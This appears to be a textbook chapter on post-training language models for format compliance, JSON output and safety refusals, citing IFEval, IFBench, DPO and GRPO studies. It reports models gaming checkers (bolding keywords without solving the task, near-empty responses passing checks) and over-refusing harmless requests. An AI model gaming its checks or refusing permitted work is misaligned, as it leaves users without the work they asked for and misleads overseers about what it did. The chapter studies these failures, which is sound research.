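A model can take its turn, sound like an assistant and stop in the right place, yet still give four bullets to a user who asked for exactly three. It can learn the chat format once because that format is the same in every conversation, but it has to fit each response to constraints such as "exactly three bullets, no commas", which change from one request to the next.

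Structured output, such as JSON (a text format for data in named fields), leaves even less room for error because a program has to parse it. A person can ignore "Sure, here it is" at the top of a list, but the same words before a JSON object can make the whole response unusable. Models also use JSON for *tool calls*, which are messages that name a function for other software to run and supply its arguments.

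Code can often check whether a response followed a format instruction or produced the required structure, so RLVR, in which a program supplies the reward, is an obvious alternative to preference pairs.

### How IFEval scores a constraint

IFEval is the standard test of whether a model follows explicit constraints. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as word counts, required keywords and a fixed closing phrase. Each of its 541 prompts adds one or more of these instructions to an ordinary task.

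The strict score for a response $r$ and an instruction $i$ is 1 if the program finds that the response follows the instruction, and 0 otherwise. This can be unfair to a response that complies in substance, so there is also a loose score:

$$\mathrm{loose}(r,i) = \max_{t=1,\dots,8}\ \mathrm{strict}\big(T_t(r),\, i\big)$$

Each $T_t$ is a way of cleaning up the response. The three basic ones delete the first line, delete the last line, and strip the asterisks that mark bold or italic text. The eight possible combinations, including using none, each give a version of the response, and the response passes if any version passes.

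Suppose a user wants an email to a baker that contains no commas and ends with "P.S. I do like the cake". The closing phrase is an example from the IFEval paper, and the rest is an illustration. The model returns three lines:

```
Sure, here it is:
Thank you for the sponge.
P.S. **I do like the cake**
```

| Instruction | Strict | Loose | Reason for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No commas | 0 | 1 | The only comma is in the first line |
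| End with the given phrase | 0 | 1 | The asterisks prevent an exact match |

Loose scoring can also pass responses that failed. A response that exceeds a word limit may meet it once the first line is removed, so Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a supplement. They report each score both as the share of instructions followed and as the share of prompts with every instruction followed. On the strict measure in November 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of prompts.

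The program checks nothing else about the response. An email containing only "P.S. I do like the cake" would pass both checks.

### Training examples that carry constraints

The direct way to teach this with SFT is to attach constraints to ordinary instructions, generate responses, and keep the ones that comply. Tulu 3's SFT data includes synthetic prompts of this kind, and the earlier Nemotron-4 340B was trained on synthetic instructions combined with constraint types from IFEval itself.

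In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate version to adapt the open model Qwen3-32B for a company's internal applications. They needed it because instruction-following and formatting errors made up 37.9% of the failures they found in real traffic. They wrote 54 constraints by hand and had a language model produce variations, along with a checking program and test cases for each. After they discarded constraints whose checks were inconsistent, 43,000 remained. They attached these to existing requests, in either the user's message or the system message, and ended up with 26,000 training examples.

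SFT on this constraint data alone raised Qwen3-32B's score on a Russian version of IFEval from 0.770 to 0.798. Mixing the data with general and tool-calling data gave 0.787. These gains are small, but the model had already been through extensive post-training, so they measure what more constraint data adds to a competent chat model.

For following format instructions, having plenty of instruction data seems to matter more than selecting the best of it. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares methods that select a smaller, higher-quality subset of an instruction dataset. It finds that the selected subsets helped on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset remained better on IFEval.

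### Constraints the model has not practised

When developers build training data from IFEval's 25 constraint types, a high score may mean only that the model has practised those types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces IFBench, which has 58 new constraint types, each with a checking program, as in IFEval. One requires a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences, and another requires every *N*th word to be in French. The 300 prompts come from real user conversations that had not been released.

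The SFT version of Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 72.8% on IFEval and 20.7% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute gaps like this to overfitting. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, but they also deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, such as keeping to a sentence ratio, which few people could do without counting.

Their training experiments are better evidence, although they used reinforcement learning instead of SFT. The researchers trained a model on 29 new constraint types, separate from those in IFBench, plus 5 to 25 types from IFEval. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on how many they added. The numeric range in a constraint also mattered. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on that range. Training on a wider range that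 included the tested one worked about as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better.

By mid-2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with 2 billion parameters, so the test no longer separated them well. On IFBench, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50%. These IFBench scores show how poorly the skill transferred at the time, but they don't show what the best systems can do now, several generations later. The most recent figures for a deployed system come from Tsymboi and colleagues, whose finished model scored 0.85 on instruction following, compared with 0.83 for a model about seven times its size.

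### Using the checker as a reward

Pyatkin and colleagues used their checking programs as the reward for RLVR. They trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that scored above the group's average more probable. Their best run started from Tulu 3 8B after SFT and DPO, and raised accuracy from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Accuracy rose most on IFBench's word constraints, from 7.0% to 48.1%.

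They also compared RLVR with DPO, using the same prompts and checking programs. To make preference pairs, they took responses from five other models and paired a response that met every constraint with one that broke at least one constraint. The table gives IFEval accuracy first and IFBench accuracy second.

| Starting model (8B) | No further training | DPO on checked pairs | GRPO with the checker |
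| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 72.8 / 20.7 | 76.9 / 25.2 | 85.8 / 28.6 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT and DPO | 81.1 / 25.5 | 79.7 / 29.3 | 89.7 / 30.6 |

GRPO clearly beat DPO on IFEval. On IFBench it led by 3.4 points in one case and 1.3 in the other, and 1.3 points is about four prompts out of 300. The two methods also used different training data, since GRPO learned from the model's own responses and DPO from those of other models. DPO might have done better with pairs of the model's own responses.

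A program, not a person, judged the responses in both arms, including the DPO pairs, and this matters more for the question of preferences. Converting the program's verdicts into pairs also discarded some of them, since a prompt yields a pair only if at least one response gets everything right. The best of the five models got everything right on 26% of prompts, and the models tended to succeed and fail on the same prompts.

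Tulu 3's general preference stage, which used DPO, raised the SFT model's IFEval score from 72.8% to 81.1%. GRPO applied directly to the SFT model reached 85.8%, so a model can achieve higher compliance without the preference stage. But that stage still helped, since GRPO finished about four points higher when it started from the DPO model.

SFT is not strictly necessary either. Pyatkin and colleagues ran the same kind of training on Llama 3.1 8B directly after pretraining and got 88.2% on IFEval and 54.1% on IFBench. Three models in the comparison that had earlier post-training scored only 44.6% to 45.9% on IFBench. The base model may have done better because its training template had it reason before answering. A base Qwen2.5 model trained in the same way reached similar scores but solved only 15.3% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, so it was not a good general assistant.

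### One schema and three mechanisms

Developers usually specify the format of structured output with a JSON schema. The schema below requires an object with exactly one field, `total`, whose value is a number.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {"total": {"type": "number"}},
  "required": ["total"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Suppose the model has to use it to answer the pastry problem from the previous section, where the correct total was $694.

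**SFT on examples.** The prompt contains the schema and the problem, and the response is `{"total": 694}` followed by the end marker. The SFT loss gives a brace no more weight than any other token, even though a single missing brace makes the output unreadable. Small error rates also add up over a long output. If a model picks an acceptable token 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-token object will be valid 98% of the time, but a 500-token object only 61% of the time. *RL-Struct* (2025) reports a similar pattern in SFT-trained models, with a correlation of −0.65 between validity and schema complexity, which it measures by nesting depth and number of required fields.

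**A reward for valid output.** The model generates several responses of its own, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it fits the schema and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then compares each reward with the average of the others. For $K$ responses, one common formula is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

A positive $A_i$ means that training will make the response more probable, and a negative one that it will make it less probable.

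| Response | Fits the schema? | $r_i$ | $A_i$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `{"total": 694}` | Yes | 1 | +0.67 |
| `{"total": 894}` | Yes | 1 | +0.67 |
| `{"total": "694"}` | No, the quotation marks make it text | 0 | −0.67 |
| `The total is 694.` | No, it is not JSON | 0 | −0.67 |

Training encourages the response with the wrong total as much as one with the right total, and it discourages two other responses that have the right total. A developer who knows the answer can add a check for the correct total. If all four responses had failed, every $A_i$ would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

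**Constrained decoding.** This method leaves the weights alone and changes how the software picks tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains one implementation. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. After each token it works out which tokens could come next under those rules, and it blocks all the others:

$$p'(w \mid s) = \frac{m(w,s)\; p(w \mid s)}{\sum_{v} m(v,s)\; p(v \mid s)}$$

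Here $p(w \mid s)$ is the model's probability for token $w$ after the text $s$, and $m(w,s)$ is 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 if it doesn't.

Blocking tokens that would break a schema does not change the relative probabilities of the valid ones. Suppose the correct total is 694, the output so far is `{"total": `, and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a quotation mark, 0.3 to 894 and 0.1 to 694. The schema requires a number, so the software blocks the quotation mark and rescales the other probabilities to 0.75 for 894 and 0.25 for 694. The output will now fit the schema, but the wrong total is still three times as likely as the right one.

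### How far the guarantee reaches

OpenAI's figures from August 2024 separate the effect of training from that of constrained decoding. On its benchmark of complex schemas, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 scored 93% after training to understand such schemas, and 100% with constrained decoding as well. The older gpt-4-0613 scored under 40%. OpenAI does not say what kind of training it used, and the two models differed in many other ways, so the rise from under 40% to 93% doesn't measure the effect of SFT. The further gain to 100% is easier to interpret because only the decoding changed.

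The 100% applies to the schemas in that benchmark. OpenAI supports only part of the JSON Schema language, and an output can still be invalid if it reaches its length limit before the closing brace. The model can also decline an unsafe request, and the developer then receives a refusal message in a separate field.

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested constrained decoding on a much wider collection of 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software. The table shows how often the output fitted the schema in four of the collection's groups. The first two columns can be compared directly because both show output from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Guidance is an open-source decoding engine.

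| Schemas | Model alone | With Guidance | OpenAI's service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 89% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 12% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 9% |

Constrained decoding helped most on difficult schemas, but it also often failed, usually because an engine couldn't handle some feature of the schema or ran out of time. OpenAI scored low because it rejected schemas, not because its outputs violated them. It accepted only 9% of the largest GitHub schemas shown here, but every output for that 9% was valid. Guidance did best overall, though the project behind it also released the benchmark.

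The constraint's effect on answer quality is less clear. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model is about to write "89,000", the grammar blocks the comma, and the model writes "890000" instead. Earlier researchers had found that requiring JSON made reasoning worse, while others blamed those results on poor prompts and schemas. In Geng and colleagues' tests, every engine did at least as well as the unconstrained model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.8% on GSM8K with Guidance, compared with 80.1% unconstrained. The schema in those tests put a reasoning field before the answer field, so the model could still work through the problem before answering.

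An object can fully comply with its schema and still contain a wrong total, a wrong date or the wrong customer's name. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores the values in each object as well as its compliance with the schema.

### Demonstrations or rewards for JSON and tool calls

Constrained decoding cannot supply the right values and doesn't cover every schema, so the model's own training still matters. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning using a validator-based reward on a set of complex schemas. Llama 3.1 8B produced correct output 36.5% of the time before this training, 60.6% after SFT and 79.7% after reinforcement learning. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the figures were 28.5%, 56.5% and 72.5%.

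The SFT model was at a disadvantage because Lu and colleagues could not obtain enough valid JSON for their most complex schemas, either from automatic generators or by prompting other models. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such examples, because the validator can score whatever the model produces. Their reward also gave partial credit for the valid portion of an output and included the score of a learned reward model. In addition, they had the model write comments on the structure as it generated the output. In a shorter experiment with the smaller model, those comments contributed more than the partial credit did. The 19-point gap for the 8B model is therefore not due to the reward alone.

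Reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT did not carry over consistently to tool calls. On the live part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test, reinforcement learning scored 70.1% against SFT's 52.7% for the larger model, but 57.0% against 64.1% for the smaller one. Much of the larger model's low score after SFT came from requests that no available tool suited. It correctly avoided calling a tool in only 25.5% of those cases, down from 60.1% before training.

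SFT looks much stronger where good demonstrations exist. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained six Qwen3 chat models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three public datasets of tool calls with reference answers. They compared SFT, GRPO, and SFT followed by GRPO, with each stage of the combined version using half of the data. For SFT they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. They scored each model by the share of examples for which it reproduced every reference call.

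When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, SFT was best in 15 of 18 settings. The 8B model, for example, went from 75.3% to 87.7% on one dataset with SFT and to 84.4% with GRPO. When the examples came from different datasets, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 settings, but its average lead over SFT was under one point. Individual settings differed widely in both directions. After training on Glaive, the smallest model scored 45.5% on another dataset with SFT and 70.9% with GRPO. After training on ToolACE, the 4B model scored 75.5% with SFT and 41.4% with GRPO.

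The supply of demonstrations could reasonably explain the disagreement with Lu and colleagues. SFT does well when someone can provide correct outputs, and a reward helps when outputs are easier to check than to write. But the two studies also differ in other ways. Laskar and colleagues did not test preference pairs or equalise compute, and GRPO uses far more compute per example than SFT.

SFT can also make reinforcement learning possible. In *R2IF* (2026), which trains models to make tool calls, skipping the initial SFT hurt a 3-billion-parameter model more than a 7-billion-parameter one. Smaller models produce more malformed output early on, so most of their attempts get almost no reward, much like the case above where every $A_i$ is zero.

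When Tsymboi and colleagues rewarded exact matches with the reference tool call, their model learned to call a tool whenever it was uncertain. They fixed this by adding prompts where no tool was relevant. The final run, which used no preference pairs, raised the Russian BFCL score from 58.2% after SFT to 66.7%.

### What the checker misses

The more heavily developers train a model against a checker, the more it matters what the checker fails to test. Pyatkin and colleagues gave one of their trained models a word problem about a flower shop, with instructions to use certain keywords, highlight at least six sections and write at least 972 words. The model repeatedly printed the keywords in bold and did not attempt the problem. Quality on ordinary requests also fell. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, their best Tulu run scored 21.3, down from 33.5 before reinforcement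 learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

They repaired much of the damage with a reward model trained on preferences. If $V$ is the checker's reward, $S$ is the reward model's score and $\alpha$ is a threshold near the average score, the combined reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > \alpha \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le \alpha \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

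Better writing raises a response's reward only if the response meets the constraints. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but IFEval fell from 92.2% to 86.1%, and IFBench fell from 44.6% to about 30%, losing most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints.

Tsymboi and colleagues ran into the same problem when their model began to return almost empty responses that passed every check. They added a penalty for any response that a reward model scored below the average for a stronger model's responses to the same prompt. Training an SFT checkpoint with both the checks and this penalty raised its Russian IFEval score from 0.787 to 0.827. In a separate run from the same checkpoint, the preference signal from a general reward model, without constraint checks, improved open-ended answers but did not teach the model to follow constraints, and the IFEval score fell slightly to 0.773.

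Code cannot check some constraints, such as a request for a particular style, but a language model can judge them without comparing two responses. In *VerIF* (2025), a reward that combined code with a language model's checks produced an IFEval score of 84.5%, compared with 74.7% without the language model. Researchers also continue to work on preference methods. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) tests one on IFEval, IFBench and a third benchmark that needs a model as judge.

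Preference training is therefore not needed for a model to follow checkable constraints or produce valid JSON. Demonstrations can teach both, and where they fall short, a checker provides a more direct signal than preference pairs do. The case for preference training is stronger for requirements that nobody can write as a rule. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes a system whose developers used GRPO for tool calls and for explicit compliance rules on financial topics. The rules kept missing implied recommendations and softly worded forecasts, so the developers had compliance officers annotate responses and ran DPO on the resulting 2,038 pairs.

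## Refusal as a learned response

Unlike following a format instruction, refusing means not doing what the user asked. Prompts seldom include instructions on when to decline, so the model has to learn from training which requests to turn down and what to write instead.

### Reasons for declining

A refusal is a response that partly or completely declines an instruction. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) maps the reasons for refusals using more than 8,600 examples from public datasets for instruction tuning and preference training. It distinguishes what a model should not do from what it cannot do, and the second group contains two different cases.

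- A *safety refusal* declines something the model should not do, for example because it is illegal or would expose a person's private information.
- An *admission of ignorance* says that information is missing. The event may have happened after the pretraining data ends, or the user may want a bug fixed without having supplied the code.
- A *statement of inability* says that the model lacks a skill or a channel, as when a user asks a text-only model for a picture.

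One response can have several reasons. A text-only model that receives a request for a gory picture should not draw it and also cannot.

Someone writing a training example can usually tell from the request alone that it is dangerous, but whether "I don't know" is the right answer depends on what the particular model learned in pretraining, which the request does not show. Asking the model to admit uncertainty does not always help either. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) told a small Portuguese-language model to say so if it was unsure of dates, names or numbers, but it never did on four factual questions. When asked when the football club Flamengo was founded, its answer changed from one invented date in 1924 to another in 1985.

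Most experiments on how models learn to refuse are about safety refusals.

### A refusal as a training target

SFT trains a model on refusals in the same way as on any other response. In one training example from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), the instruction is a request for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house, and the response begins "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model, I cannot". The SFT loss doesn't mark the request as dangerous, so developers have to hope that the model generalises from such examples and refuses other dangerous requests.

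At the start of training, much of that loss can come from the first few tokens. Suppose a model gives "I'm" a probability of 0.02 as the first token of its reply, which adds 3.9 to the loss. Suppose also that after "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model, I", it gives "cannot" a probability of 0.95, which adds only 0.05. The model already predicts the rest of such a sentence well, so training mostly has to make it start one. This fits the finding of Lin and colleagues that chat models and their base models disagree most at the start of a response, partly over words of apology and refusal.

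*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested how much the opening matters by rewriting it. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety responses. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and on the safe half of XSTest, where the requests sound harmful but are harmless.

| Form of the safety responses | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with harmless requests |
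| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal sentence, then a reason | 2% | 39% |
| Refusal sentence only | 3% | 48% |
| Reason, with the refusal sentence last | 2% | 60% |
| Reason only | 2% | 71% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 2% | 44% |

All five versions declined nearly every harmful request, but they differed in what else they declined. The model in the first row refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained on reasons alone gave instructions. A polite opening with no refusal in it increased refusals of harmless requests almost as much as the refusal sentence did, so the problem seems to come from repeating a fixed opening, regardless of its wording. The models that had learned the refusal sentence also had a more concentrated distribution over the first token, both on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resembled them. A stock opening makes the start of a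 response very predictable, and a single alarming word in the request can be enough to trigger it.

Kim and Kim showed this fairly directly. In one version of the data they put the refusal sentence only on the responses to training requests that contained the word "shoot", about 51 of the 256. The share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. For three of the other four trigger words they tested, the share moved by two points at most. (It also fell for "money", which is harder to explain.)

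The model in the fourth row of the table never saw a refusal sentence in its safety examples, but it still declined harmful requests, with openings such as "It is highly illegal and dangerous". It complied slightly more often on a second set of harmful requests, 6% against 2%. So the first tokens matter because they begin either a refusal or a compliant reply, and they don't have to include a particular apology.

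A model can start to refuse and still produce harmful content. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined a model fine-tuned on harmful data and grouped 110 harmful requests by the probability that the reply would begin with a refusal. In the highest group, where that probability was above 0.9, the model went on to produce harmful content for 22 of 32 requests. The fine-tuning had changed what the model wrote after an apology. The paper's proposed defence trains the model on the complete refusal, as ordinary SFT on whole responses also does.

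### How few examples it took

Bianchi and colleagues ran something close to a controlled experiment on where refusals come from. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model, on 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, then repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 safety examples added. The harmful requests in these examples came from a public collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot, and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, most of which were refusals.

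Without safety examples, 44 of the model's first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 100 examples lowered the average harmfulness score, and adding 500 to 1,000, between 2% and 5% of the training data, lowered it substantially. Harmfulness fell when measured by a model trained on human ratings of harm, by OpenAI's moderation service, and in a smaller comparison by hand. Results were similar for a larger base model, LLaMA 13B, and a different one, Falcon 7B. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 500.

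The added examples must have caused the change, since the models differ in nothing else. LLaMA 7B had no preference stage in this experiment, so safety refusals can appear without preference training. GPT-3.5, which wrote the refusals, did have preference training, but LLaMA 7B learned them only by imitation.

The model learned a rather narrow form of refusal. When the safety examples were phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?"), it complied with harmful *instructions* more often than when the examples were phrased as instructions. With 2,000 safety examples, it gave over-cautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts. This over-caution depends on the ratio of refusals to ordinary answers in the dataset.

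Another of their results suggests that a model has much of the knowledge relevant to refusal even without safety examples. The model trained without them usually rejected a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but wrote an argument for the same claim when told to. It could recognise the claim as objectionable, or at least produce text that did, but general SFT had not taught it to refuse instructions on those grounds.

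### Base models that already refuse

Base models also refuse some harmful requests, so SFT is not the only source of refusals. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to each of three base models and counted the responses that opened with a common refusal phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

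Contamination may explain some of these refusals, but not all. Two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, date from after the release of ChatGPT, and their pretraining text may include its refusals. Readers of the post also pointed out that developers now filter pretraining data and add synthetic instructions to it, which makes the word "base" less exact. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, learned from web text collected before ChatGPT existed, and it also refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public, refused 13%. When the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, often by claiming that it did not understand or could not help. Assistants in ordinary text sometimes refuse requests, and a model predicting what an assistant would write may have learned this from the web.

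*SafeEvo* (2026) reports that models given only pretraining refuse between 15% and 48% of harmful queries. Developers can also deliberately teach refusal during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) does this by adding regular safety reflections. Before any SFT, a set of attacks drew harmful completions from the ordinary base model 9.9% of the time, compared with 2.9% and 1.0% for two versions trained with the reflections.

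SFT mainly makes refusal more reliable. A base model's refusals depend heavily on the wording around the request, as Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% shows, and Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact rates. After post-training, the model refuses most harmful requests in its normal chat format, and no more harmless ones than before. The 90% refusal rate reflects all of the chat models' later training, which need not have been SFT alone. In Qwen and Gemma, the same pattern of internal activity underlay refusals before and after training, which suggests that training strengthened something already present. In LLaMA 1, the internal patterns did not match well, and the base version refused briefly and bluntly while the chat version moralised at length. Tuning may have built a partly new mechanism there, although the model's general weakness could also explain the difference.

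SFT can also make a model less likely to refuse. Base LLaMA 7B refused about half of the harmful requests that Kissane and colleagues gave it. After SFT on Alpaca alone, it gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 requests in an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues. The two teams used different requests and scoring, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. A drop in refusals still makes sense, because SFT teaches the model to comply if nearly every training example shows an assistant doing what the user asks.

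### Safety SFT and failed DPO in Manacá-1B

Menezes and colleagues give the most detailed account of teaching refusal to a model that lacks it. They trained Manacá-1B, a 1.72-billion-parameter model, from scratch on Brazilian Portuguese. After general SFT on 291,223 examples, the model's second generation refused only about 1–3% of 218 held-out harmful prompts.

The project tried DPO three times, twice on the first generation of the model and once on the second. The first attempt used preference pairs from an existing corpus. The second paired a good refusal (chosen) with the harmful answer the model had given (rejected). The third used about 28,400 pairs from a third-party dataset, plus a second public dataset. The team then turned to *safety SFT*, a dedicated round of SFT with refusals as the target responses.

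| Training | Generation | Result on harmful prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General SFT | Second | Refused about 1–3% of 218 |
| DPO, pairs from a corpus | First | No improvement |
| DPO, pairs with the model's own answers | First | Refused 0 of 16 |
| DPO, third-party pairs | Second | Still complied |
| General SFT, then safety SFT | Second | Refused 97.2% of 218 |

The small safety SFT dataset contained 1,539 refusals written for 465 harmful prompts, 280 examples of helping with legitimate requests, and 1,700 general examples. Two earlier mixtures had made the model refuse far too many harmless requests, so the team adjusted the proportions until it refused fewer. The final model wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 harmless prompts.

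The 97.2% refusal rate comes from an automatic check of the wording (95% confidence interval 94.1% to 98.7%). When the researchers read the six responses that the check had not counted as refusals, they found that four were refusals in unexpected words and only one was harmful compliance. The best of four other Portuguese-language models refused 70.6% of the same prompts. Safety SFT seems to have made the model slightly worse in other respects, since its score on a Portuguese version of IFEval fell from 27.8% to 22.2%.

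The second DPO attempt is the puzzling one. In its longer round, the training figures looked excellent, with accuracy reaching about 1.0 and the *reward margin* reaching 1.03. Yet the model refused none of the 16 held-out prompts and complied with all four training prompts the team tried.

### What a reward margin of 1.03 means

The arithmetic removes most of the puzzle. In DPO, the reward of a response is $\beta\, h_\theta(x,y)$, where $h_\theta$ is, as before, the amount by which training has changed the response's log-probability. The margin $m$ is the difference between the rewards of the chosen and the rejected response:

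$$m = \beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]$$

Writing out $h_\theta$ and rearranging gives the quantity that matters for behaviour, which is how probable the refusal is compared with the harmful answer:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{m}{\beta}$$

The team used a $\beta$ of 0.1, so a margin of 1.03 is a shift of 10.3 nats. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) Training therefore raised the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer by a factor of about 30,000. Even a shift this large may not make the refusal more probable than the harmful answer, because that depends on the whole sum on the right-hand side. If the refusal began 15 nats behind, it is still 4.7 nats behind after training, and the harmful answer remains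 about 110 times as probable.

A starting gap of that size is not unusual, because log-probabilities add up over a response. If both responses have 50 tokens and the refusal's log-probability is on average only 0.3 nats lower per token, the refusal starts 15 nats behind.

The reported accuracy has the same limitation. As usually defined for DPO, it is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward, and the reward measures how much a response's log-probability has changed since the start of training. An accuracy of 1.0 means that training made the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one in nearly every pair, but the model may still assign the refusal a lower probability than the alternative.

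DPO can also make a refusal more probable as a whole without making the model likely to start one. The DPO loss compares finished responses, but the model generates one token at a time. The refusal's own reward was +0.85, so its log-probability rose by 8.5 nats over the whole response, but the loss doesn't require any particular part of that gain to fall on the first token. If that token began at a probability of 0.1% and gained 2 nats, it would end at about 0.7%, and the model would almost always begin by complying. In SFT, a first token at 0.1% adds 6.9 to the loss, and the loss on that token stays high until the token itself becomes probable.

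Menezes and colleagues similarly conclude that developers should never treat the margin as a sign of success without reading the model's outputs. They also call the margin perfect, but a margin has no maximum. At a margin of 1.03, the loss on a pair is about 0.31, down from 0.69 at the start, and the gradient still has about half its original weight. The run lasted 153 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The experiment can't rule out that longer or stronger training would have made the refusals more likely than the harmful answers.

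The results also call for caution because they come from one small model. The preference sets the team built for the first generation were small, and zero refusals in 16 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 19%. The third attempt had plenty of pairs, but they came from elsewhere and may not have shown the refusals the team wanted. Nobody trained the same starting model on the same prompts and refusals with both DPO and safety SFT, so the contrast between 0 and 97.2% is not a controlled comparison of the methods. All three attempts also applied DPO to a model that hardly ever refused. Developers more often apply it after an SFT stage that already includes refusals, which is an easier task.

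Still, the failure is not surprising, since DPO has to raise the probability of the chosen response a lot when that response starts out very improbable. Demonstrations taught safety refusals to a model like this, and DPO would probably have needed those demonstrations first.

### Whether refusals share an internal representation

A model that learns to decline dangerous requests may also become better at saying that it doesn't know, depending partly on whether the two kinds of refusal share anything inside the network. Researchers study this through the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. A *refusal direction* is the average difference between the activations for requests that the model refuses and those for similar requests that it answers. Researchers can compare the directions for two kinds of refusal by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are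 identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and one asks for something it should not provide. The other two are nearly identical to these but answerable. In six models, the directions for ignorance-based and safety-based refusal had a similarity of between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, which suggests that the two kinds of refusal overlap substantially but not completely.

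Transfer between the two kinds of refusal was uneven. A simple classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their harmless counterparts also sorted the ignorance cases correctly 80–86% of the time. A classifier trained on the ignorance cases was correct on only 58–63% of the safety cases, where guessing would give 50%. Features specific to each kind of refusal appeared mostly in the later layers. Son and colleagues describe a process in which the model first selects refusal and then the reason for it. They kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so the result may not hold for borderline cases.

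Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests and of requests beyond the model's abilities. They found less overlap between refusal directions than Son and colleagues did, with typical similarities between 0.4 and 0.6 and some pairs almost unrelated. Safety refusals grouped together, separately from refusals due to inability or missing information. The prompts may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since Son and colleagues matched topic and wording within each set, while Joad and colleagues drew most of their categories from different datasets.

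Yet when Joad and colleagues amplified any one of these distinct directions, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with nearly the same trade-off each time. The manner of refusing varied with the direction, from citing a policy to asking for missing details. A finer breakdown of the activations showed a core of features common to many categories, plus a long tail of features tied to particular styles. This is compatible with the account in which the model commits to refusing before it settles the details.

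A model's judgment that a request is harmful appears to be separate from its decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), activations at the end of the user's instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the template tokens just before the reply grouped by whether the model would refuse. That separation would explain why the LLaMA model rejected a hateful claim stated as an opinion but argued for it when asked to. The model could represent the harm without representing refusal, and safety examples may work largely by linking the two.

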